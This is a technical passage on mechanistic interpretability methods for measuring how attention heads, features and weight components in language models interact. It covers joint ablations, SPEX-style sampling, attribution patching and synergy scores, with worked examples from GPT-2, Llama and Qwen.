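A full decomposition of the Dallas example could use the three groups Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group on its own, which leaves four joint interventions, one for each of the three pairs and one for all three groups together.

| Groups suppressed together | What the result would help to show |
|---|---|
| Dallas and Texas | Whether the shortcut from Dallas matters once the Texas features are off |
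| Dallas and "say a capital" | Whether the capital features depend on information about the place |
| Texas and "say a capital" | Whether the two main contributions add or depend on each other |
| All three | How much of the answer the three groups account for |

The experiment would have to repeat the single suppressions too, because all seven effects must be measured at the same activation values. The simplest choice is to leave each group at its normal activation or set it to zero, with a second series at −1 to see whether the conclusions depend on the strength of the suppression. The log-odds of the right answer are a better output than its probability, which barely changes near 0% and 100%. With two values per group, the model has eight states, including the intact one. Running all eight covers both removal and restoration, because both use the same prompt.

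Ameisen and colleagues usually suppressed each group over the range of layers where suppression had the largest effect. Within that range they held the MLP outputs at preset values, so suppressing one group could not affect another there. If the range included the layers that contain the Texas features, suppressing Dallas could not weaken Texas in those layers, and the results would not show the dependence between them. Recomputing the features layer by layer preserves such effects, but errors accumulate.

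A researcher would then repeat the eight runs on several prompts, such as those about Oakland and Savannah, and calculate the atoms for each prompt before averaging. The researcher should do all the runs in the original model, once with attention frozen and once with attention allowed to change. Under the minimum rule, at most seven of the 18 atoms can be nonzero, so the results would be easy to read. Neither of the Anthropic papers decomposes the Dallas or addition example this way.

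### What can go wrong with feature groups

One concept is often spread over many features. In a prompt about the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the initial D mattered for the acronym. Treated as separate components, the three features could look like substitutes, even though the model may use them as one signal. The number of such features also depends on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders produced narrower features.

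Grouping reduces this problem but relies on judgment. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which at least prevented them from choosing groups to fit the results. The groups may still not carry over between prompts. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in three languages, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active in all three, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs.

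The graph can't replace the joint interventions, because its edges don't show how contributions combine. Suppose two features each contribute 1 to a third, which receives 2. The edges are the same whether the third feature's threshold is 0.5 or 1.5. If the threshold is 0.5, removing one contributor lowers the third feature's activation from 2 to 1 and removing both lowers it to 0, so the contributions add. If the threshold is 1.5, removing either contributor switches the third feature off.

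Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which hides other interactions. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads matter because they change where the name movers attend, and an attribution graph would not show that dependence. The graph also leaves out inactive features, including backups that become active only when something else fails. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are one ablation away from becoming active, which is close to what conditional co-ablation does with heads.

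The replacement model may also compute the answer differently from the original. In a test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. The transcoder can also merge a chain of interactions into one feature. When the 18-layer model completed an analogy about Copenhagen, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers in a version with a separate transcoder for each layer, but this interaction was not visible in the cross-layer version.

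Running the experiment in the original model avoids most of these problems, but not the one posed by the error nodes. If part of the Texas signal is in the error nodes, suppressing the Texas features leaves that part in place, and the group looks less necessary than the concept is. The published examples are also favorable, since Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

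### Access and open tools

These interventions require a model's weights, or at least an interface for reading and overwriting its activations. Outside researchers can't do this with Haiku's text output alone, so they would have to use an open model. Training a transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for two million features on the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, and about 3,800 hours for five million features on the nine-billion-parameter version. Once the transcoder is trained, eight runs per prompt take almost no compute.

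Anthropic released its software for viewing attribution graphs under an open license, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers a circuit tracer as of 2026. The site also has features for Gemma 2 2B, including one that it lists as raising the logits of both "Texas" and "Austin". This feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the activations at one point in the model rather than imitating an MLP layer. The feature would fit equally well in a "Texas" group and a "say Austin" group, so a decomposition that separates the two would have to assign it to one of them arbitrarily.

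### Components defined in the weights

Another option is to split up the model's own weights, as Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) did in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A second network estimates which subcomponents matter at each token. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the subcomponents estimated not to matter is partly or wholly removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 matter at each token.

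Unlike transcoders, this approach covers attention as well as MLP layers, and its subcomponents can span several heads. It also doesn't seem to split concepts further as capacity grows. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders kept adding features.

Although the training removes subcomponents in combination, it doesn't measure redundancy. If two subcomponents cancel each other, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both doesn't, the method has to count both as important. If either one is enough to produce the output, the method can count one as important, always keep it, and treat the other as removable. Since training favors as few important subcomponents as possible, it will tend to miss the substitute. To measure redundancy, a researcher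 would still have to remove sets of subcomponents and measure the effects.

One of their examples would suit a three-part decomposition. In the second layer, a subcomponent q responds to verbs such as "is" and helps heads attend to earlier words. It works with two others, k₁ and k₂. k₁ responds to "it", and k₂ responds mostly to "there" but also to "it". The attention score from "is" to an earlier "it" therefore includes a term for q with k₁ and a smaller one for q with k₂. Each term is zero if either of its two subcomponents is missing.

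Suppose these terms are 3 and 1. Restoring q with k₁ then adds 3 to the score, restoring q with k₂ adds 1, restoring all three adds 4, and every other set adds nothing. The minimum rule gives three atoms:

- {q,k₁}{q,k₂}: 1, which either pair can produce
- {q,k₁}: 2, which requires that pair
- {q,k₁,k₂}: 1, which requires all three

The decomposition correctly shows that q is indispensable and that k₁ and k₂ can partly replace each other, but its last atom appears only because the two terms are added.

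Braun and colleagues have released their code, but the method has been shown to work only on small models, and its guarantee about combinations is approximate. When they searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to remove, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320. They argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack. Even so, subcomponents that look irrelevant when removed at random can matter a great deal when removed in a particular combination.

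## Hundreds of heads: estimating interactions from sampled interventions

Most of the joint experiments so far started from a short list of heads or groups that earlier work had identified. Without such a list, there are many more combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

Testing every pair is just about feasible. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) took 1.7 seconds to run 120 questions through Llama-3.1-8B with one combination of heads removed. At that speed, testing all the pairs would take ten days on one GPU, and all the triples almost ten years. But testing only pairs would make three interchangeable heads look irrelevant, because one of the three would always be working. Faster methods remove many heads at once, in random combinations, and estimate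 the interactions from the results.

### Six heads and six removals

A model with six heads has six single effects and 15 pairwise interactions. Measuring them one by one takes 21 runs, not counting the intact model. If only two of these 21 terms differ from zero and no larger set of heads interacts, six runs can be enough.

| Heads removed | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 5 |
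| 1, 4, 6 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 6 | 3 |

Each row is an equation. If e is a single effect and i an interaction, the first row gives

e₁ + e₂ + e₄ + i₁₂ + i₁₄ + i₂₄ = 3.

Six equations can't normally determine 21 unknowns. But with only two nonzero terms, losses of 2, 3 and 5 are possible only if one term is 3, the other is 2, and both apply in the second row. The term equal to 2 applies only in the second and fourth rows, so it must be the interaction between heads 4 and 5. The term equal to 3 applies in the first, second and last rows, so it must be the effect of head 2.

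Without the last row, the term with value 3 could also have been an interaction between heads 2 and 4, because every remaining run that removed head 2 also removed head 4. Two terms are called aliased if they can't be distinguished using a given set of runs.

This approach is called compressed sensing. If k of N possible terms are nonzero, the number of random measurements it needs grows roughly as k log(N/k), so adding nonzero terms raises that number much more than adding candidate terms does.

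### Treating interactions as noise

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated only the effects of individual heads. They set random subsets of Llama-3.1-8B's heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 100 grade-school math problems each time. They then estimated every head's effect with a lasso regression, which pushes small coefficients to zero. Removing the five heads with the largest estimated effects lowered accuracy on the full test by an average of 41 points when the estimates used 100 subsets, and 52 points when they used 300. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by less than two points in both cases.

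The ranking is less reliable than these figures suggest. Even with 300 subsets, the regression recovered only 53% of the top five heads that Bair and colleagues found by testing each head individually. They attribute this to two heads causing most of the damage, 35 points together, so it hardly matters which heads fill the other three places.

Their results also suggest that interactions are more than noise. They compared two slower searches. One tested each of the 1,024 heads alone and took the top five. The other took the best head, retested the rest with that head removed, and repeated this until it had five. If effects added, both searches would choose the same heads. Removing the heads chosen by the second search caused larger losses in all four capabilities they studied, including 55 points for math, compared with 48 for the first search, and 88 for swearing, compared with 60.

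### SPEX: reading interactions from designed masks

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) also estimate interactions in *SPEX*. They designed the method for the words or sentences of a prompt, but the same mathematics applies to heads. In a prompt, the method can detect, for example, that "never" and "fails" together make a review positive.

SPEX uses Fourier coefficients, one for each set of components. A set's coefficient is the average of the output over all combinations of present and missing components, with a plus sign if an even number of the set's members are missing and a minus sign if an odd number are. For example, if either of two heads, A and B, is enough for a logit difference of 4, the output is 4 unless both are missing, when it is 0.

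- coefficient of A = (4 + 4 − 4 − 0) / 4 = 1
- coefficient of B = (4 + 4 − 4 − 0) / 4 = 1
- coefficient of A and B = (4 + 0 − 4 − 4) / 4 = −1

Each head has a nonzero coefficient, even though removing either one alone from the intact model changes nothing, because the average includes runs in which the other head is missing.

Kang and colleagues assume that few coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets of at most about five members. Their procedure has four steps.

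1. Choose eight random selections of components, each with a switch that flips its members between present and missing. The switches have 256 joint settings, and each setting is a mask. With so few masks, the coefficients fall into 256 bins, and only the sum in each bin is measurable. If few coefficients are large, most bins hold at most one of them.
2. Repeat the masks with some fixed selection of components flipped. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if the selection contains an odd number of the set's members. The pattern of reversals over several such selections identifies the set.
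3. Take those selections from an error-correcting code, the kind that protects messages on a noisy line. The set can then be identified even if noise has corrupted some of the signs.
4. Subtract each identified coefficient from the bins that contain it, which may leave other bins with a single large coefficient. Three different assignments to bins make this more likely.

The resulting formula predicts the output for any combination. The procedure takes about 20,000 runs for 100 components. Kang and colleagues' formula for the number of runs gives about 38,000 for 1,024 components, which would take 18 hours at the speed Butler and colleagues measured.

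### ProxySPEX: fewer runs if interactions are hierarchical

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs about tenfold by adding one more assumption. They noticed that when a set has a large coefficient, the sets formed by removing one of its members usually do too. This held more than 80% of the time for words in film reviews and for images with captions.

ProxySPEX uses ordinary random masks. Butler and colleagues fit the outputs with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, keep the largest (about 200 were enough in their tests) and, if it helps, refit their values. A decision tree splits on one component at a time, so it finds a pair easily when at least one member also has a coefficient of its own. The trees do badly when an interaction has no accompanying lower-order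 terms, which Butler and colleagues confirmed on an artificial function containing only ten five-way terms.

They also tried the method on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a multiple-choice test of US history. They studied three blocks of three layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. For each block, they measured accuracy on 120 questions with 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours. They used the fitted formula to decide which heads to keep when pruning the block. On the remaining 111 questions, the pruned models were more accurate than those chosen by a lasso without interactions or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers.

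The pruning result is good evidence that interactions among heads carry usable information. The evidence for the finding about layers is weaker. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. Each head's contribution therefore depends on how many other heads remain in its layer, and this alone creates interactions within a layer. The scaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase with depth, but it makes the absolute amounts of interaction hard to interpret.

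The random subsets also keep about half of the 96 heads, and almost never fewer than 33 or more than 63, so the formula describes a heavily damaged block. Nobody has used it to predict the subset effects that Jansma's decomposition needs. This is possible in principle, but predictions for removing one, two or three heads from the intact model would be extrapolations.

### Deciding whether to add pair terms

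Estimating interactions costs more runs than estimating single effects, so it helps to know when they are needed. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, proposes a test based on a general equation for such measurements:

y = Ax + w.

Each row of A lists how much one intervention changes each component. The vector x contains the unknown effects, y contains the measured changes in the output, and w is the residual. An intervention that changes only heads 2 and 5, by amounts a₂ and a₅, gives y = a₂x₂ + a₅x₅ + w. The regression of Bair and colleagues has this form.

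If x contains only single effects, more measurements can't reveal a pure interaction. Suppose the output is the product a₁a₂ and both components start at zero. Changing either one alone has no effect, and both gradients are zero. Changing both changes the output, but the equation has no term for their interaction, so the change ends up in w. Erramilli adds a column to A for each product of two components. With 64 components, this increases the number of terms from 64 to 2,080. In an artificial system with four nonzero terms, two of them interactions, 64 to 72 random measurements were enough to recover the interacting pairs and predict new results. Methods without pair terms explained less than half of the variation even with 256 measurements.

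Erramilli recommends starting with single effects and testing their predictions on interventions not used in the fit. Pair terms are worth adding only if the error is larger than measurement noise and the new terms reduce it consistently. The new interventions also help expose aliased terms, which fit the original data equally well but predict different results elsewhere.

Whether pair terms are needed depends partly on the choice of components. Erramilli compiled a small transformer that detects the letter A followed by B. Single effects predicted the transformer's output perfectly when the components included the finished detector. They explained only about half of the variation when the components were just "previous letter is A" and "current letter is B", and adding the product of the two restored a perfect fit.

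#### GPT-2 small needs an interaction

For the IOI task, Erramilli measured 240 combinations of removed heads from three groups: the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers. The basic model gave each group its own effect, which could vary freely with the number of heads removed. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each version's predictions explain, for combinations left out of the fit.

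| Interactions added | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Name movers and backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

The most useful interaction is between the name movers and the negative name movers, which are not substitutes. As with L10H7 in the earlier experiments, the negative name movers lower the logit difference less once the name movers are removed, because they have less of a signal to suppress. Removing the negative name movers raises the logit difference by 2.27 points when the name movers are intact, but by only 0.44 when they have already been removed.

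Including the interaction between the name movers and their backups hardly improves the predictions, although the interaction is large when both groups are missing entirely, as Gong and colleagues also found. Erramilli explains that an interaction that is strong at this extreme can matter little on average if the sampled combinations rarely come near that extreme. Researchers looking for substitutes should therefore not rely on average prediction error alone.

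#### A refusal response in Qwen does not

The second test measured Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's preference for refusing a request over complying. Erramilli pushed the residual stream in eight layers instead of removing heads, using one direction per layer that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. On new prompts and new combinations of pushes, single effects alone predicted the preference with an R² of 0.9829. Adding all 28 pair terms raised R² to 0.9835 but slightly increased the average error.

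By the stopping rule, single effects are enough here. Given the uncertainty, including pairs could still reduce the average error by up to 5.7%, just above the 5% that Erramilli had set in advance as worthwhile, so the result doesn't prove that the pairs don't interact. It also doesn't show that larger models are more additive, because the interventions differed. The GPT-2 experiment removed whole heads, some of which are known to compensate for others, while the Qwen experiment added chosen signals to a model whose heads all kept working.

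### Shortcuts through gradients

With access to gradients, a researcher can estimate every single effect at once. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to a component's activation by the change in that activation. Only one backward pass through the model is needed, but the method treats the model as a straight line between the two activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the resulting error comes from the way later layers respond. The leading part of it is

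error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. They calculate this term from a Hessian-vector product, which measures how the gradient changes along one direction without computing the whole matrix.

| Model on the IOI task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18% | 12% | 3% |
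| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 47% | 18% |

The figures are average errors for the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. In Pythia-410M, the activations changed so much that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Individual heads can be ranked far from their true positions even where the average error looks acceptable. For example, the previous-token head L4H11 in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its true effect, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after the correction.

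These corrections apply to one component at a time. To the same approximation, the interaction between components i and j is δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ. One Hessian-vector product per component should be enough to measure this term for every pair, because a single product gives the change in the gradient at every other component when component j moves. For GPT-2 small, that would be 144 products for 10,296 pairs. Zhang and Wang instead expect the number of products to grow with the square of the number of components. In Erramilli's artificial system, 12 to 24 products along mixed directions recovered the interacting pairs among 64 components, but that system was exactly quadratic, unlike a transformer.

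The bigger problem is that derivatives at the intact model can miss substitutes. In Gong and colleagues' example of a backup with a gradient of 0, the mixed second derivative is −1, so the Hessian would still detect the pair. But it can miss three interchangeable heads. If a, b and c are each 1 when the corresponding head works and 0 when it doesn't, the output is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), and every first and second derivative is 0 when all three work. The Hessian can miss even a pair if the output is constant near the intact model, as in the OR gate that Chen and colleagues built from a ReLU.

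### Whether interactions are sparse enough

All the sampling methods depend on most interactions being close to zero. This seems to be false among the heads that matter for a task. Khemais measured three interactions between a head and an MLP layer in a Qwen model, and none was negligible, although the choice of pairs was arbitrary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head in GPT-2 small, and all of them interacted, though some only weakly. But even if every pair among the 26 IOI heads interacted, those 325 pairs would be only 3% of the model's total. Pairwise interactions can therefore be sparse across the whole model and still number in the hundreds.

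The set of important heads may not be fixed either. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attached an adjustable gate to every head in several Llama models and trained the gates to keep performance high while closing as many as possible. They repeated this from ten random starting points. For syntax tasks in an instruction-tuned three-billion-parameter model, 73% of heads counted as helpful in at least one run but only 0.7% in all ten. Math was more consistent, with 18% of heads helpful in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each enough for a task. One would expect this if many heads can do the same job.

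Large groups of substitutes are the hardest to detect. Suppose the output drops only when all m heads in a group are missing, because any one of them is enough. If each mask removes a random half of the model's heads, a fraction 1/2ᵐ of the masks will show the drop. That is one mask in eight for three heads but one in 1,024 for ten, so a sample of 5,000 masks would contain about five. Removing fewer heads per mask makes these cases much rarer. If each mask removes a tenth of the heads, only one in a thousand removes all the members of a group of three. Removing more heads helps, but it may damage the model so badly that losing the group has no visible effect.

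Such a group of m heads has 2ᵐ Fourier coefficients, one for every subset, large or small. Each is 1/2ᵐ of the full effect in size, so for ten heads the effect is spread over 1,024 coefficients of about 0.1% each. Measured as ordinary interactions from the intact model, the same effect is a single term for all ten heads, with no smaller terms to guide a search to it. Real backups compensate only in part, so they are easier to detect than this, but sampling is still much better at finding substitutes in pairs and trios than in large groups.

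For a suspected group, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects, a check that takes little compute and that Gong and colleagues used. Agreement between the two is weak evidence that the components don't interact, since positive and negative interactions can cancel. They add that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero.

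### How many prompts a claim needs

So far the uncertainty has come from which combinations a researcher tests. A second source is the choice of prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple bound for an average score between 0 and 1. To be within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to test

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

prompts. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738 prompts. A researcher who makes K estimates and wants all of them to be right at once can replace δ with δ/K. For all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's heads, the requirement rises to about 2,590 prompts, only three and a half times as many.

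Estimating an interaction with the same guarantee takes 16 times as many prompts as estimating a single score, or about 11,800 for one pair, because an interaction combines four outputs and can range from −2 to 2. This is a worst case, and actual scores usually vary much less, so Asiaee also uses intervals based on imaginary bets. The method bets against each possible value of the average and rules that value out once the bets have multiplied the starting stake by 20. In GPT-2 small, confirming that a 13-head IOI circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's behaviour took 102 samples this way, compared with 1,875 using a version of the simple bound. Unlike the formula above, both of these methods stay valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early.

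A statistically confident estimate holds only for the kind of intervention tested. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with simplified versions of it by swapping some of their internal values between inputs. One version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Similarly, an interaction estimated with half of the heads missing may differ from one estimated in the nearly intact model, however many prompts a researcher uses.

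### A design with ten groups

Testing every combination is practical for about ten components, as the ten-head experiment in GPT-2 small showed. Screening the heads first and treating groups of them as the components can bring a model with hundreds of heads within that limit. Nobody has yet run the whole procedure. The table gives the number of runs it would need with 500 prompts per step, counting one pass of one prompt through the model as a run.

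| Step | Runs, 144 heads | Runs, 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and restore each head separately | 145,000 | 1,025,000 |
| Sort the important heads into ten groups | 0 | 0 |
| Test all 1,024 combinations of groups | 512,000 | 512,000 |
| Test 100 chosen combinations on new prompts | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 707,000 | 1,587,000 |

The GPT-2 version would take about an hour and a half on one CPU at the speed of the ten-head experiment. The larger version would take a little over six hours on one H100 GPU at the speed Butler and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B, if the prompts were of similar length. The screening would then take twice as long as the combinations. Attribution patching could shorten the screening, with direct tests for any head whose estimate looks unreliable.

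Even screening every head in both directions misses a backup like L11H2. Removing the strongest group and testing the other heads again, as in conditional co-ablation, would add at most 72,000 runs for GPT-2 small and 512,000 for the larger model, but it would still miss backups for groups that the researcher didn't remove.

**Grouping.** Heads belong in the same group if they attend to the same things and respond similarly to removal and restoration. Sorting them needs no new runs, but mistakes are hard to detect in later steps. The design can't reveal that two heads in a group substitute for each other, because it always removes them together. If a group contains a helpful head and a harmful one, their effects can cancel. The check proposed by MacLeod and colleagues needs no extra runs here, since the joint effect of each group is one of the 1,024 combinations and the screening has already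 measured the single effects.

If each group has one fixed replacement value per prompt, the runs that test combinations of the ten groups cover both removal and restoration. The researcher can report each prompt's atoms next to the 45 pairwise interactions. If an interaction has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, 500 prompts give a standard error of about 0.013, which is small enough to compare all 45. MLP layers and heads outside the ten groups keep running throughout, so they can compensate without appearing in the results.

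Taking the largest or smallest of 1,024 noisy outputs exaggerates the extremes, and the atoms depend on exactly those values. The researcher should therefore fix the groups, the replacement values and the list of important combinations before testing them on new prompts, which should include different sentence templates as well as different names. A result that holds on both the original and new prompts could still depend on the choice of replacement value, which only a repeat with another value would reveal.

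## Heads ranked by synergy in their activity: what observation adds

All the experiments on heads described so far disturb a model and measure what changes. It takes much less compute to record what the heads do while the model runs normally and look for redundancy and synergy in the recordings. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) did this for several open models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, then damaged the heads that scored highest for synergy.

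### Information that persists between tokens

Integrated information decomposition extends partial information decomposition to a system that changes over time. For two heads, A and B, the sources are their activity at one token and the target is their activity at the next, so the method splits

I(A now, B now; A next, B next).

Information can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic at each of the two moments, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. For example, one atom is copying, where only A carries the information now and each head carries it at the next token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of the 16. Their synergy score is the information that the two heads carry only together at both moments. Their redundancy score is the information that each head carries by itself at both moments.

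Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, ran a similar analysis and gave the formulas. They applied the minimum rule at both moments and then inverted over both lattices. The redundancy score is the smallest of four amounts, namely the information that A and B each give about their own next activity and about the other's. The synergy score combines all 16 running totals. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that the first study also used the minimum rule, and Rosas worked on both papers.

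The table gives the scores for three idealised pairs of heads, in bits.

| Pair of heads | Redundancy score | Synergy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both always have the same activity, which determines their next activity | 1 | 0 |
| Neither is predictable alone, but whether they match carries over to the next token | 0 | 1 |
| Each determines its own next activity and is unrelated to the other | 0 | 2 |

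The last row follows from the formulas, although neither paper mentions it. Nine of the running totals are nonzero, and their signed sum is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. Under the minimum rule, two contributions that simply add count as synergy, and here that happens at both moments. Two unrelated heads can therefore get a higher synergy score than two linked ones. Real heads fall between these cases, but a high score may partly reflect a steady pattern of activity that other heads don't share.

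### From pairs of heads to a ranking

The recordings come from 60 prompts of six kinds, such as correcting grammar and writing a dialogue. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. For every head and token, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the length of the vector that the head gathers from the positions it attends to.

Length reflects how strong a head's signal is but not its content. A name mover that copies "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another could produce outputs of the same length. The length is also measured before a matrix writes the head's output into the residual stream, so it doesn't show how much the head adds there. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the measure a simplification.

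They calculated both scores for every pair of heads and averaged each head's scores over all its partners. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other, so the result shows only how a head compares with the other heads. Suppose three heads have synergy scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and redundancy scores of 5, 4 and 3. The third head ranks as the most synergistic, even though its redundancy score is ten times its synergy score. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the scores themselves. In both methods, a head's average doesn't show which partners contributed to it.

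In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the most synergistic heads are in the middle layers and the most redundant are in the early and late layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle group the synergistic core. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they recorded experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative MLP networks within a layer, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. They took the ranking method from *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, which linked redundancy to sensory and motor processing and synergy to complex cognition.

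Zhang and colleagues found a similar concentration in the middle layers of five models, using recordings from ten grade-school math questions. But when they analysed MLP layers without attention, synergy rose more gradually with depth, so the location of the core depends partly on which components a researcher records.

### Damaging the high-ranked heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the ranking with three kinds of intervention.

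| Intervention | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating heads one after another, most synergistic first | Five random orders | Larger change in the model's next-token probabilities |
| Adding random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads | The most redundant heads, and random heads | Largest loss of accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems; the redundant heads caused the smallest |
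| Training only the 50% most synergistic heads by reinforcement learning | The 50% most redundant heads, and a random 50% | Higher accuracy on MATH, by 5.0 and 1.4 standard deviations |

The ablation result held in all four models Zhang and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek, where they removed experts. In Gemma3-12B-IT, they ablated heads in three orders. Accuracy fell most when they started with the synergistic heads, less in random order, and least when they started with the redundant heads. The training experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads. The standard deviations measure how consistent the advantage was across runs, not how many more problems the model solved. When the researchers trained the model on example solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

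Together these results are good evidence that the high-ranked heads matter, but they don't show that the ranking itself is informative. The random heads came from the whole model, while the high-ranked ones are concentrated in the middle layers, so damaging any middle-layer heads might have done as much harm. A better comparison would use other heads from the same layers, as Wang did for the community of induction heads.

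The small effect of damaging redundant heads is also hard to interpret. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute it to robustness, since redundant parts can stand in for one another. But they added noise to all the redundant heads at once, which should have done a lot of harm if those heads were substitutes for one another. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing the name movers and their backups together did far more damage than removing either group alone. Either the redundant heads' substitutes are outside the group, or these heads contribute little to solving math problems.

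### Two heads with the same activity

Suppose heads A and B are both active when a prompt repeats a name and inactive otherwise. Later layers use A's output to raise the logit difference by 4, but B writes in a direction that no later component reads.

| A | B | Logit difference | Occurs when the model runs normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 4 | Yes |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | Yes |
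| Active | Inactive | 4 | No |
| Inactive | Active | 0 | No |

A recording contains only the first two rows. If half of the prompts repeat a name, each head carries one bit about the output, and the minimum rule classifies that bit as redundant. But under intervention, setting A alone changes the logit difference by 4, setting B alone doesn't change it, and setting both changes it by 4, so Jansma's decomposition classifies the whole effect as unique to A.

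More data would not help. The recordings would be identical if later layers read B instead of A, or if either head alone were enough, because these arrangements differ only in the last two rows. Neuroscientists face a similar problem. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017) proposes a measure of how much of the sensory information in neural activity contributes to behaviour. It relies on how activity and choices vary together across trials, so it could not separate A from B, which never differ.

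The synergy score is even further from a causal effect, because it isn't calculated from the model's output. Two heads can score highly because their joint activity persists from token to token, even if nothing downstream uses either head's output. A pair can also score zero when a later component depends on both heads together, if their activity at one token doesn't predict their activity at the next.

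Observation and intervention agree in some systems. In Jansma's logic gates, observing an input's value is equivalent to setting it, because the two inputs are independent and nothing else influences the output. Heads in a language model don't meet these conditions, because they all depend on the same prompt.

### A test of joint action

The ablations also do not show whether the high-ranked heads act jointly. Suppose the heads' contributions to the output add up, with each high-ranked head contributing 2 points and each of the others 1. Removing the high-ranked heads first would then do more damage than removing heads at random, even though the heads do not interact.

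Another complication is that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured the effect of their ablations as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact and ablated models. For small changes, this is roughly half the variance of the changes in the logits, so doubling the changes quadruples the divergence. If removing either of two heads causes the same change in the logits and a divergence of 0.01, removing both gives a divergence of about 0.04. This is twice the sum of the separate effects, even though the heads' contributions to the logits simply add.

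A direct test would compare the pairs with the highest synergy scores, the pairs with the highest redundancy scores, and ordinary pairs from the same layers whose heads have similar effects when removed individually. For each pair, the researcher would remove each head alone and then both together, and calculate the interaction from the logit difference. Compared with the ordinary pairs, the high-synergy pairs should have more negative interactions if their scores indicate that the heads depend on each other, and the high-redundancy pairs should have more positive interactions if their scores indicate that the heads are substitutes. If interactions are similar across all three sets, the scores don't help predict how heads act together.

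With 100 pairs in each set, the test needs 300 joint removals and at most 600 single removals. This would take about 26 minutes on one GPU at the speed Butler and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B with 120 questions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not run such a test.

### Whether observed data can reveal causes

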